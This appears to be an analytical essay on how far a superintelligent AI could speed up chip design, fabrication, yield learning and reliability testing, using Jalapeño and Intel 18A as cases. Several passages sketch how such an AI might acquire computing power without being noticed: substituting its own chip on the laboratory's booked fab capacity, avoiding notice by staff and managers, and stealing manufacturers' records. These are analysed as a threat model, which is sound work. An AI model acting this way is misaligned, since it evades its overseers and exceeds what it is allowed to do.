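A designer has to find one circuit that works, but a verifier has to rule out faults in every situation the chip might meet, and there are far too many to try them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. A processor is even harder to test exhaustively, because its behaviour also depends on everything it has stored.

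Engineers therefore test a carefully chosen sample. Verkor's second agent designed a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers and tested it on 918,000 cases, roughly one in every 20 trillion possible cases, including the values that most often reveal mistakes. The unit is tiny, but the agent spent three-quarters as long on it as its predecessor had spent on the whole processor, and most of the effort went into tests.

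On the TurboQuant accelerator, too, the agent put the most effort into verification and meeting the timing target. To save space, the design used 16-bit numbers wherever it could, so its answers differed slightly from those of the reference software. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause to tell whether it was harmless rounding or a fault. Most were harmless, but one came from a unit for computing exponentials, which used too crude an approximation and made large errors on some inputs.

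This care is worthwhile because a mistake may require new masks, which cost more than $30 million for one of the newest processes, according to Krishna and colleagues. Verification takes up to 70 per cent of a project's effort, by the estimate given earlier. If it also took 70 per cent of the time and an AI sped up only the other work, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project could go at most about 1.4 times as fast.

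But much of that effort is human work that an AI could also take over, such as writing tests and tracing faults. The computer time is harder to reduce. If a chip runs at 1 GHz and a simulator handles 1,000 of its clock cycles per second, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes more than eleven days. Verkor had few simulation servers, so it tested the accelerator with a language model whose context held only 64 tokens, or word fragments. Verkor suggested that a server farm or an emulator would have allowed 32,000. The 80-hour figure therefore leaves out testing that a company would want before paying for masks.

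### Whether Intel's computers set its pace

The comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* include a long argument about how much this computer time matters. Yudkowsky had guessed that the 18-month doubling time might shrink to 17 months if Intel's human engineers had computers from ten years ahead, or grow to 19 months if they had computers from ten years back, because Intel spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories.

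A commenter called GenericThinker objected that engineers have to simulate a chip before making it, and that computers from 1998 could not have simulated the chips of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines could run the simulations at a cost Intel would hardly notice, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might take more computing power.

Jed Harris, the former Intel engineer quoted earlier, had spent two years in the company's process engineering group. He then told Yudkowsky that the guess was wrong. To make a chip faster, engineers have to find its slowest signal paths and check that their fixes work, which requires realistic physical simulation. If the simulation is crude, they have to leave wider safety margins, which makes the chip slower. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on such simulations.

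When pressed for a number, Harris guessed that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster with the same designers. He pointed out that cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the extra computing must have done the extra work. That is good evidence that Intel could not have designed its 2008 chips on much older computers, but weaker evidence that faster computers would shorten the cycle so much. By Amdahl's law, a cycle can become a hundred times shorter only if human work takes up less than 1 per cent of it, and chip companies employ hundreds of engineers on a design because human work takes up much more than that. Harris also expected no gain in the manufacturing process, which sets how many transistors fit on a chip, so Yudkowsky may have been nearly right about Moore's law in the strict sense of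 transistor counts, even if he was wrong about design.

The argument resumed in 2012 on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essay. A critic of Harris's view argued that computer time did not seem to set the pace of progress. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially while Moore's law continued, so Intel's progress should have slowed if its simulations had to run on a single fast processor. If they could run on many processors at once, Intel could have bought more computers and pulled ahead of its rivals.

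A defender of Harris answered that a company buys only enough computing to keep to its schedule. If engineers spend 30 per cent of their time waiting for simulations, removing the wait has limited value, especially when computers will be twice as good in a year or two. He added that Nvidia does pay for expensive emulators and depends on them. His answer explains why Intel didn't spend more, but in giving it he concedes that simulation was one delay among several.

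The critic also treated Intel and AI as separate questions, and the one about AI matters more here. Intel's human engineers work slowly enough to mask the time spent on simulation. Without them, simulation might become the longest remaining delay. If each year of progress needs one month of simulation, an AI that thought instantly would progress twelve times as fast as people do. The one-month figure is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any figure. If simulation took four months of each year, the AI would still progress three times as fast.

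Better chips would not necessarily shorten that month. A computer twice as fast halves the time needed to simulate a given chip, but the next chip is usually more complicated, and the defender of Harris stressed that computer speed and chip complexity have tended to grow together. If they continue to, progress is twelve times faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating. The month of simulation limits progress like the factory delay in the previous section, except that an AI can shorten it by using more computers.

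### Which simulations can run side by side

Separate tests can run at the same time. A team with a thousand servers could give each one 918 of the adder's 918,000 cases and finish almost a thousand times sooner than with one server. Alternative designs can also be tested in parallel, as can different settings for the layout software, which Verkor's agent searched systematically. The time needed for this part of the work depends mainly on how much computing power the AI has, and a laboratory that trains leading models has a great deal.

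A single long test, such as starting an operating system or running a large AI model from beginning to end, has to be simulated one clock cycle at a time, however many servers are available, because each cycle starts from the state in which the last one ended. Several processors can share the work within each cycle by simulating different parts of the chip, but they have to exchange signals at every step and soon spend more time communicating than computing.

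Emulators reduce this problem because their reprogrammable chips imitate the whole circuit at once. At a thousand times the speed of simulation, the eleven-day test above would take about 17 minutes. Engineers can also save the emulated chip's state at many points and start a detailed simulation from each, which turns one long test into many short ones. But loading a new design onto an emulator takes time, and the emulator reproduces only the chip's logic, so engineers can't use it to find wires that are too long or parts of the chip that will overheat.

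Finding and fixing faults is also sequential. If each correction requires a night of tests, ten rounds take ten nights, however many servers run the tests. A superintelligence would gain more from making fewer mistakes than from thinking faster, since a design that is right on the second attempt needs only two nights. Current agents make many mistakes that they discover only from the tools. The first Design Conductor, for example, often built paths that were too slow and found out only when it read the timing report.

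Another obstacle, which Harris mentioned in 2008, was that few programmers could write simulation software that made good use of many processors, and changing such software was even harder. A superintelligence could presumably do both. Its simulations would still take up servers that other people wanted, and often paid software licences, so laboratory staff might notice them. But Verkor's first agent did its layout with free, open-source tools, so a lack of licences would not stop an AI that had enough servers.

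### What formal proof could replace

A proof that the adder always gives the correct answer would cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, so its logic would need no further tests. Proof software works poorly on large blocks, but engineers can often break a hard proof into smaller steps that the software can handle. That takes skill and patience, which companies use sparingly. A superintelligence would have plenty of both, so it could probably replace much of today's random simulation with proof.

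Somebody first has to state what to prove, and current AI is poor at that. Wang and colleagues had their system write assertions, which are precise statements about how a circuit must behave, for 83 real designs. Formal tools proved 57.8 per cent of the assertions and found counterexamples to 33.3 per cent. When the team inserted faults into the designs, the assertions caught only 18.3 per cent of them, compared with 10.2 per cent for the underlying model alone. An assertion can be true and still miss most faults. For example, proving that a buffer never reports itself both full and empty does not show that it never loses data.

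Better assertions would catch more faults, but a proof compares a design only with its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the specification leaves out a case that real software depends on, a chip proved to match it will still fail on that software. Engineers discover such gaps by running real programs on an emulated chip, so proof would reduce long sequential testing but not eliminate it. An AI that designed a chip for its own use would have an advantage, because it would know exactly which programs it intended to run.

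A proof about logic also doesn't show whether signals will arrive on time or the supply voltage will hold steady. Engineers check these with physical simulation, whose accuracy depends on measurements. In *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*, Li (2026) explains that the laws of physics give a simulator its structure, but many of its numbers, such as the resistance of contacts and the variation between transistors, have to be measured on test chips. Engineers then compare the simulator's predictions with further measurements before they trust it.

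Li, who works for Nova Silicon, nevertheless predicts that autonomous AI will design chips "tens to hundreds of times faster" than teams that include people. He gives no calculation. A hundredfold speed-up would cut an 18-month project to five or six days, and any computer runs the AI had to wait for would have to fit within that time. This seems possible for a conventional AI chip on an established manufacturing process, if the designer makes few mistakes, has plenty of servers and can use a design kit that the factory has already checked against real wafers. A tenfold speed-up, to about eight weeks, would be much less demanding.

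The radical designs that might give a 32-fold gain in one step are harder to speed up this way, because running a simulation faster doesn't make it more accurate in conditions that nobody has measured. An AI designing such a chip would have to build and measure test circuits, or send the design to the factory without knowing whether it would work.

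## From finished design to working chips

Even if an AI could finish a chip design in a week, a factory would still need months to make the chip. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* puts fabrication and packaging at four to six months at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Jalapeño and most other advanced AI chips. Kazunari Ishimaru, of the new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, says the wafer alone takes nearly six months, and the whole process from first concept to shipment takes about three years. Some of this time is physically unavoidable because each layer has to go on top of the last. Much of the rest is spent waiting in queues, and some goes to precautions, such as inspections and trial runs, that people could choose to skip.

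### Masks and layers

A mask shop draws each mask with electron beams and then inspects it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written when 10- and 7-nanometre processes were new, gives an expected turnaround of about nine and a half days per mask. That includes drawing, which took about 30 hours per mask on an older machine and takes about 10 on a newer one with 262,144 beams. Eighty masks at 10 hours each would keep one machine busy for 33 days, but a shop with several machines can draw masks in parallel, and the fab can start on the first layers before the last masks arrive. Masks therefore probably delay the start of fabrication by a week or two.

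In a fab, overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes of 25. An advanced process has from 600 to more than 1,000 steps. Fabs usually measure their speed in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor, told Semiconductor Engineering that the average is 1 to 1.5 days and that the best fabs manage 0.8. A chip with 100 mask layers would take 100 to 150 days at the average rate and 80 at the best. These figures are several years old, but they still fit the 120 days that *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives as typical for a 2-nanometre process.

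A fab has to print layer 39 of a wafer before layer 40, however many machines it has. But a day per layer is far longer than the physical work takes.

### Why wafers spend most of their time waiting

*Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 22 lots on a production line run by the disk-drive maker Seagate. The average lot took 23.4 days, but machines worked on it for only 20 per cent of that time, or less than five days. It spent 29 per cent in racks, waiting for a machine. The other 51 per cent included transport, loading, repeated work and holds. The fastest lot took under 10 days and the slowest almost 46. The line uses older, smaller wafers than TSMC's advanced fabs and doesn't make AI processors, so the proportions at TSMC may differ.

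Fabs have queues because their machines are expensive and owners want to keep them busy. A standard approximation for the average wait at a machine is

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (a² + b²)/2 × S

Here S is the average time the machine spends on a job, ρ is the fraction of the time it is busy, and a and b measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are. If a and b both equal 1, the average wait is as long as the average job when the machine is busy half the time, four times as long at 80 per cent and 19 times as long at 95 per cent. Rahman and colleagues caution that real fabs break the formula's assumptions, partly because wafers return to the same machines repeatedly. But an ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very little work can run at its raw processing speed, which is consistent with the formula.

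Fabs manage their cycle time rather than minimise it because, according to EmbeddedRelated, getting close to the minimum means making fewer wafers. An AI in control of a fab could remove most of the queues by running it half empty, which would give it its first chips sooner but fewer chips later.

Queues also depend on demand, so waits can grow even when the physics of chipmaking hasn't changed. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) reports that the wait for a chip order rose from about 12 weeks in late 2019 to 22 weeks in October 2021, during the pandemic shortage.

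The time a fab spends on caution is harder to separate from the rest of its production time. The worst bottleneck on Seagate's line was an inspection step, and halving the wait there would have shortened the average cycle by 7.2 per cent. Halving the waits at the five worst steps would have shortened it by about 19 per cent. A fab in a hurry could skip some inspections, but it would then find faults later, after doing more work on bad wafers. A manager at KLA, which sells inspection equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that the fabs with the best cycle times check more than others do.

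### What priority buys

A customer in a hurry can ask for a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at each machine. Tassel and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a fab with 1,071 machines. Under ordinary scheduling rules, regular lots took 71 to 73 days, of which only 17 were processing. Hot lots took 27 days, compared with a minimum of 20, so priority removed most of the waiting. If priority worked equally well on a process that normally takes 120 days, a hot lot would take about 40 to 45.

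The team then trained a neural network to decide which lots to process next. It cut the time for regular lots by 26 per cent, to 52 days, but hot lots still took more than 26 days. Better scheduling can't save much time for a prototype that already has priority, because it spends little time waiting. A superintelligence might schedule better still, but for its first chips it would gain far more from a hot lot, which people can already buy.

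Even the 17-day minimum includes some avoidable waiting, because many machines handle one wafer at a time while the rest of the lot waits. Leachman's example is a lithography scanner that needs one minute per wafer but holds the lot for 45 minutes. Rapidus plans to process wafers singly at every step. It is aiming for 50 days per regular lot and promises hot lots in 15, according to van Gerven. In simulations Ishimaru showed, single-wafer processing and smaller lots cut the cycle time by up to 60 per cent. However, some machines process fewer wafers per hour this way and production costs more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

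Rapidus had working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, 12 days after its first lot entered the line (Converge Digest, 2025). But these were test transistors, which don't need all the layers of wiring in a finished processor, and the company doesn't plan mass production until 2027.

Hot lots also yield few chips. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that Jalapeño's main die measures about 840 square millimetres. About 60 such dies fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so a lot of 25 wafers would give at most 1,500 chips, too few to fill one 2,048-chip group of Jalapeño racks. An AI could use a hot lot to test its design quickly, but it would need many more wafers to gain much computing power.

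### Two ways to count Jalapeño's design time

OpenAI puts Jalapeño's design time at nine months, but Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. The nine months began with the first code describing the chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk.

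Tape-out was in November 2025, so the nine-month count must start around February 2025. By then OpenAI had been hiring for about seven months, and it had an architecture concept by late 2024. The nine-month count leaves out much of the work of deciding what to build, which an AI would also have to do.

OpenAI credits its models with exploring possible designs and shortening the cycle of measuring and verifying them. The clearest results are reductions in the area of individual blocks. AI shrank the vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8 per cent, and the matrix engine, which does most of a language model's arithmetic, by 10 per cent. Shan and colleagues add that the blocks also improved in timing and power, though OpenAI did not specify the test conditions. The area savings were useful because the die was already close to the largest that a lithography machine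 can print in one exposure. But they are modest, and are weak evidence of how much time AI saved.

Tom's Hardware says a custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, so nine months looks like a saving of at least half. If the usual figure also includes early planning, the fairer comparison is with 16 months rather than nine, and the saving is only 2 to 8 months. Some of that saving may not come from AI. Broadcom reuses large amounts of logic from earlier chips, and Shan and colleagues also credit OpenAI's spending, pragmatic choices and strong team. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same people would have taken without AI.

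### If the design had taken one day

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that a chip that reaches tape-out in nine months is not yet a finished product. The table shows how much of the project comes after tape-out. The start of coding and the arrival of the first chips are inferred from the reported durations.

| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design begin | Shan and colleagues |
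| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | Coding of the logic begins | inferred |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | Work begins on first chips | inferred |
| August 2026 | Second stepping in the fab | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | OpenAI |
| End of 2027 | Most output scheduled | Shan and colleagues |

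Shan and colleagues count three months of work on real silicon by late August, which dates the first chips to May. According to a slide described by ServeTheHome, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, so the first chips may have arrived somewhat earlier. A May arrival implies about six months from tape-out to laboratory, at the slow end of what Culpium reports for TSMC.

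The project runs for about 41 months from the first hiring to the end of 2027, and 25 of those months come after tape-out. If the nine months of design took one day and everything else stayed the same, volume production would come around March 2027 instead of December, and the whole project would take 32 months, making it 1.3 times as fast. If an AI also did the earlier planning, so that all 16 months before tape-out shrank to a day, volume production would come around August 2026, making the project 1.6 times as fast.

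The second figure is probably too generous. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a new generation of fast memory, and Shan and colleagues describe it as one of the first chips to do so after Nvidia's and AMD's. A design finished in mid-2024 might have had to wait for HBM4 or use older memory. It would also have needed production capacity that OpenAI had not yet booked.

First deployment is a better measure for an AI that needs only a few thousand chips. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, that will come about 29 months after hiring began, and designing the chip in one day would cut that to 13 months. But in September 2025, Tom's Hardware cited a report that the launch had already slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run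 models, not train them. The chips could therefore let an AI think faster or run more copies of itself, but the company would still depend on Nvidia and others for the hardware to train its successor.

### Software, faults and second versions

A superintelligence could also directly shorten parts of the 25 months after tape-out, which faster design leaves unchanged. The easiest part to shorten is probably bring-up, the work of getting software to run on the first chips. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the performance of its Jalapeño chip to within 5 per cent, so programmers can test much of their code without the hardware. After the chips arrived, AI did a large share of the programming. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that a team using Codex got three models from outside its original production plan running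 at high performance within two months. In selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. A superintelligence could plausibly have most of this software ready before the first chip arrived.

A superintelligence would save more time by avoiding a second stepping, or revised version of the chip. Each new version adds four to six months at TSMC's normal pace, plus further tests. Jalapeño's first version, A0, was good enough to run every benchmark OpenAI published in August. The second, B0, improves performance per watt by about 25 per cent. An AI in a hurry could order A0 in volume and accept the lower efficiency.

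A better designer might have put the whole 25 per cent into A0, but only if it could have found the changes without testing real chips. OpenAI hasn't said how many of those changes came from measurements. B0 also gives engineers a much better record of what happens inside the chip, and Shan and colleagues think experience with A0 probably contributed to this improvement. Some properties can only be predicted roughly. OpenAI rated Jalapeño at 700 watts, but its measured sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts on the workloads tested. Its laboratory chips ran at 1.70 GHz, and Tom's Hardware reports that engineers plan to reach 1.80 GHz. A superintelligence would make better predictions, but it would still need to measure real chips to know how much they varied.

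Caution accounts for another part of the delay. In August, OpenAI was still running production qualification, the tests that show whether a chip is fit for mass manufacture, and it planned to collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January. Some faults appear only after weeks of heat and heavy use. An AI couldn't get the results of a long reliability test by reasoning alone, but it could decide not to wait for them, especially if it could tolerate more broken chips than a company with paying customers.

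### Ordering in volume before the tests

An AI confident in its design could also start making chips in volume before testing the first ones. OpenAI's next target for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts of capacity. Shan and colleagues put the power draw of 128 chips and their host computers at about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run roughly 80,000 chips. Making that many would take about 1,330 wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer and that every die worked.

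Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced wafer. At that price, the whole order would cost $27 million to $40 million, about as much as a set of masks for one of the newest processes. A rich laboratory could afford to throw it all away if the design was wrong. It could also send one hot lot ahead and test those chips before paying to package the remaining wafers with memory. If the first lot worked, most of the volume order would already be finished, so the AI would avoid a second long wait.

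The plan would fail if too few of the dies worked. Futurum Group says reaching a commercial yield at advanced nodes now takes about a year from tape-out, compared with three to six months at mature ones, partly because each round of production gives engineers few chances to adjust the process. Jalapeño has spare parts, so a die with some faulty cores or memory channels can still be usable. A superintelligence could add more redundancy to its own design, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

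Nvidia's Rubin chip suggests how fast an experienced company can turn a finished design into shipped chips. Its main die is about the same size as Jalapeño's and uses the same TSMC process. Shan and colleagues date Rubin's tape-out to October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's, and say that systems were starting to reach customers in late August 2026. That is about ten months from tape-out to first shipment, compared with 13 planned for Jalapeño. Nvidia is probably faster partly because it has more practice and partly because it bought supplies early. In early 2026 its finance chief said it had inventory and supply commitments for shipments into 2027.

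### Getting a place in the queue

TSMC's customers have to commit to their capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. Culpium reports that they can pay a large premium for rush orders, called hot lots, but that TSMC doesn't guarantee them. Jalapeño uses a process from TSMC's 3-nanometre family, which analysts describe as sold out well into 2027. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that TSMC won't be able to build enough capacity for at least another two years. Memory is also scarce, because the type used in AI chips takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

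This queue mostly depends on who gets the existing capacity, so a superintelligence couldn't remove it by designing a better chip. It could offer more money or persuade other customers to give up their places, but either would draw attention. It might do better to use capacity its own laboratory had already booked. Customers reserve a number of wafers, so a laboratory might be able to replace one planned chip with another on the same process, provided the new masks were ready and the new chip could use the memory and packaging already on order. The AI would then avoid the six-month booking delay, and TSMC would see an established customer sending a revised design. The laboratory's own chip engineers and the managers who approve its orders would be best placed to question the change.

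## Why new manufacturing processes need physical experiments

A hot lot gets a design through a fab quickly only if the fab already has a process that works. The process also limits how far design alone can improve a chip, so an AI that wanted much smaller or faster transistors would eventually need a new process. Engineers develop a process by running wafers, measuring what went wrong, changing the settings and trying again. A superintelligence could do the thinking between runs almost instantly and would probably need fewer runs than people do, but it would still have to wait for each run to finish.

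### How engineers develop a process

One step in a manufacturing process might be etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. A machine does this with plasma, an electrically charged gas, using a recipe chosen by engineers that includes the pressure, electrical power, gas flows and wafer temperature. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) lists targets for such a step, including the depth of the hole, its width at the top, how far its sides bow outwards and how much of the protective mask survives. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, put the cost of one trial at more than $1,000. Engineers typically test about a hundred recipes out of possibly trillions, choosing them through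 experience, intuition and trial and error.

A process's many hundreds of steps have to work together as well as individually. An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States says that a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. A thousand steps form about half a million pairs that could interact, and some faults involve more than two steps. The same defect can also have several possible causes, such as contamination, uneven materials or a machine that has drifted out of adjustment, and the fab's sensors may not record the data needed to identify the right one.

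Engineers call the gradual removal of these faults "yield learning". The Samsung engineer says it has taken leading fabs one to two years. This is one person's estimate, and companies don't release most of the data that could confirm it.

Intel's 18A process offers a partial check on the Samsung engineer's range. An Intel vice president, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*, said progress on yields was "sort of erratic" when the company's new chief executive arrived in March 2025. By November 2025 yields were rising by 7 per cent a month, which the vice president called the industry average for a new process. Tom's Hardware's *The Panther stalks* takes this to mean percentage points and estimates that yields were then 10 to 15 per cent. A year later they had reached 70 per cent, according to Shilov (2026) in *Intel 18A yields hit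 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. If the earlier estimate was right, yields rose by an average of about 5 points a month. Intel's finance chief expected yields to become acceptable by industry standards only in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*. That would be about two years after March 2025, which is the top of the engineer's range.

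Large AI chips need more of this learning than small laptop chips. In the simplest standard model, which assumes that fatal defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e⁻ᴬᴰ

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A process that yields 70 per cent on dies of 100 square millimetres would yield only about 5 per cent on dies of 840 square millimetres, the estimated size of Jalapeño's die. Spare cores and memory channels would make some of the faulty dies usable.

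Some faults are so rare that small test runs usually miss them. A fault that affects one wafer in 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a lot of 25, but a fab that makes 1,000 wafers a day would see it about twice a day. This is one reason chipmakers learn faster at high volume. TSMC says that volume and a wide variety of products do most to speed up defect removal, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. A superintelligence could also miss a rare fault in small test runs if it had no reason to suspect it, although the fault would do little harm if the AI needed only a few thousand chips.

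An AI that wanted computing power rather than profit could also start production before yields were good. Intel launched its first 18A processors when yields were, in its finance chief's words, "adequate to address supply" but too low for the profit margins Intel wanted. Part of the usual one to two years is therefore spent making production profitable, and an AI with enough money could skip that part and discard most of its dies as defective.

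### Fewer rounds or shorter rounds

A superintelligent AI could reduce the number of experiments a new process needs more easily than it could shorten each one. Suppose a process needs six rounds of experiments, each of which takes three months and depends on the results of the one before, for a total of 18 months. If people spend two weeks of each round analysing results, an AI that did the analysis instantly would still need about 15 months. An AI that learned enough from each round to need only two rounds would finish in six months.

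The example is simplified, but the numbers are realistic. At the usual 120 days per wafer, one to two years allows only three to six complete, consecutive rounds.

Engineers can sometimes improve a process before a round is complete. Intel could report monthly gains on a 120-day process because its engineers measure wafers partway through. Tom's Hardware explains that they can fix a fault as soon as they find it and use a standard model to predict the yield of the wafers that are just starting. If they find a fault in April on wafers that won't be finished until July, they can fix it for the wafers that enter the fab in May.

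Engineers also use short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the steps they want to study. They might etch a test hole, cut the wafer open and look at the hole under an electron microscope. This can take days instead of months. But if the loop ends at step 60, they can't see a defect that step 50 would cause at step 350.

Running experiments in parallel can also save time. In a split lot, engineers process the wafers in one box with different settings, so a lot of 25 can test 25 recipes in a single pass. If five settings each have three plausible values, ten lots could cover all 243 combinations in one round. This works only when the AI can list the possibilities in advance, so it fails when the first results raise a question that nobody had thought of, such as why a new etching recipe weakens a layer that the fab adds two months later.

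Companies limit how much they change at once, partly because a fault is easier to trace when fewer things have changed. TSMC's N2 process introduced a new kind of transistor and no other major change, according to *TSMC's N2 Production Launch* (Hutcheson, 2026). TSMC left supplying power from the back of the wafer to a later process. Intel's 18A introduced both together, and TechSpot reports that some insiders thought this was too much risk at once. N2 entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC says its yields improved faster than those of the previous generation, according to *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (TechNode, 2026). At that point Intel still had most of the work of improving 18A's yields ahead of it.

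The comparison is imperfect because N2 also had many more customers' chips to learn from. Still, it suggests that the large steps discussed earlier would be harder to take in manufacturing than in design. A superintelligence could tell more causes apart at once than Intel's engineers could, so it could risk more changes per round. But a process meant to be many times better than today's would probably need many changes, and the AI would have to find out how they affected one another.

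Even when learning goes well, high-volume production can be more than a year away. In August 2026, Intel's finance chief said that defects on its next process, 14A, were falling faster than planned and faster than on any Intel process since the early 2010s. Intel still planned high-volume production for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

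### Testing years of wear in a few weeks

A chip that works on its first day may not last. Over the years, electric current pushes metal atoms along the wires until gaps form, and thin insulating layers break down. Both are among the kinds of wear that manufacturers have to consider for a new process under JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), a standard from the chip industry's standards body. Heat speeds up many of these changes, so engineers run chips in ovens instead of waiting for years. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, AF, which is how many times faster the chips age:

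AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Tstress)]

Tuse and Tstress are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier to the damaging change, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, chips used at 55°C and tested at 125°C have an acceleration factor of about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is then equivalent to nearly nine years of use. The JEDEC standard requires testing 77 chips from each of three lots and allows no failures. A pass gives 90 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of such chips would fail the same test.

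Testing chips at higher temperatures saves time. Texas Instruments says most modern chips are tested for 300 hours at 150°C. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* estimates that chips age 258 times as fast at that temperature as in normal use, so the test simulates nearly nine years of use in less than two weeks. But engineers can't keep raising the temperature, because JEDEC warns that too much heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, or prevent some that would. Above 180°C, for example, a test can miss damage caused by mechanical stress in the metal wires. Higher voltage further speeds up some kinds of wear, including the breakdown of insulators.

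The result also depends heavily on the activation energy, which engineers have to measure for a new material. If it were 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the six-week test would represent only about two and a half years of normal use. Engineers can estimate it by testing chips at several temperatures in parallel and comparing how fast they fail. Escobar and Meeker (2007) review the statistical models for this and for other stresses, such as voltage. Testing more chips is not always a substitute for testing longer. Testing ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time would reveal just as much about random failures, but might reveal nothing about wear that starts late.

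An AI could accept less assurance that its chips would last. If it ran them at 55°C and planned to replace them after a year, a test of under five days at 125°C would be enough. Heavily used chips run hotter. If they run at 85°C, the test ages them only about 10 times faster than normal use, so the same assurance takes more than five weeks. The AI could also start manufacturing during the test, so reliability testing would probably delay it by weeks at most.

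### How much a superintelligence could learn from little data

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need few experiments is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In this story, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and humanity receives a message from another universe as a series of picture frames, encoded in flickering stars and sent ten years apart. People work out much of the other universe's physics from the first few frames. Yudkowsky concludes that real scientists come nowhere near making full use of their data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

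The claim about the apple is a thought experiment. When the LessWrong post *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* offered an early AI system as an example, Yudkowsky replied that the system did not support the claim and was "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

*That Alien Message* accepts that a single bit of data, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, weighted by how likely they are. It also accepts that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

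The first of these limits leaves a superintelligence plenty of room to do better than human engineers. Kanarik and colleagues built a game in which players searched for a good recipe for etching a hole, using a simulator instead of real wafers. A random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the target, or about one in 33,000. Fifteen yes-or-no answers that each halved the possibilities would narrow them by that factor, because 2¹⁵ is about 33,000, and each trial returned several measurements and a picture. The best human player spent $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes in 21 batches at the game's prices and the engineers' average of four recipes per batch. In principle, a much better player could have needed far fewer recipes.

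The second limit is a bigger problem for chipmaking. General relativity is a short law that applies everywhere, so almost any moving object provides some evidence about it, but yield depends on thousands of facts about particular machines and materials. If nobody has measured how a new film behaves next to a new metal, or how much contamination a newly installed machine sheds, old data may contain very little information about either. Even in the story, the Einsteins have a theory that works well on the first two frames, then wait ten years for the third and have to make major revisions when they see it.

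Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, respond to this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website. They agree that a fast mind would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that thinking can often replace experiments. An AI might find the answer in old data, devise a faster test, run many rough tests in parallel, or change many things at once and work out afterwards what each change did. It might also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

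Each of these has a counterpart in a fab. Short loops are faster tests, and split lots run tests in parallel. A design with spare parts and wide safety margins works if any of several guesses about the process is right. Fabs also record a great deal about every wafer, and this old data could be valuable. But an AI in a laboratory that only buys chips would have those records only if the manufacturer shared them or the AI stole them.

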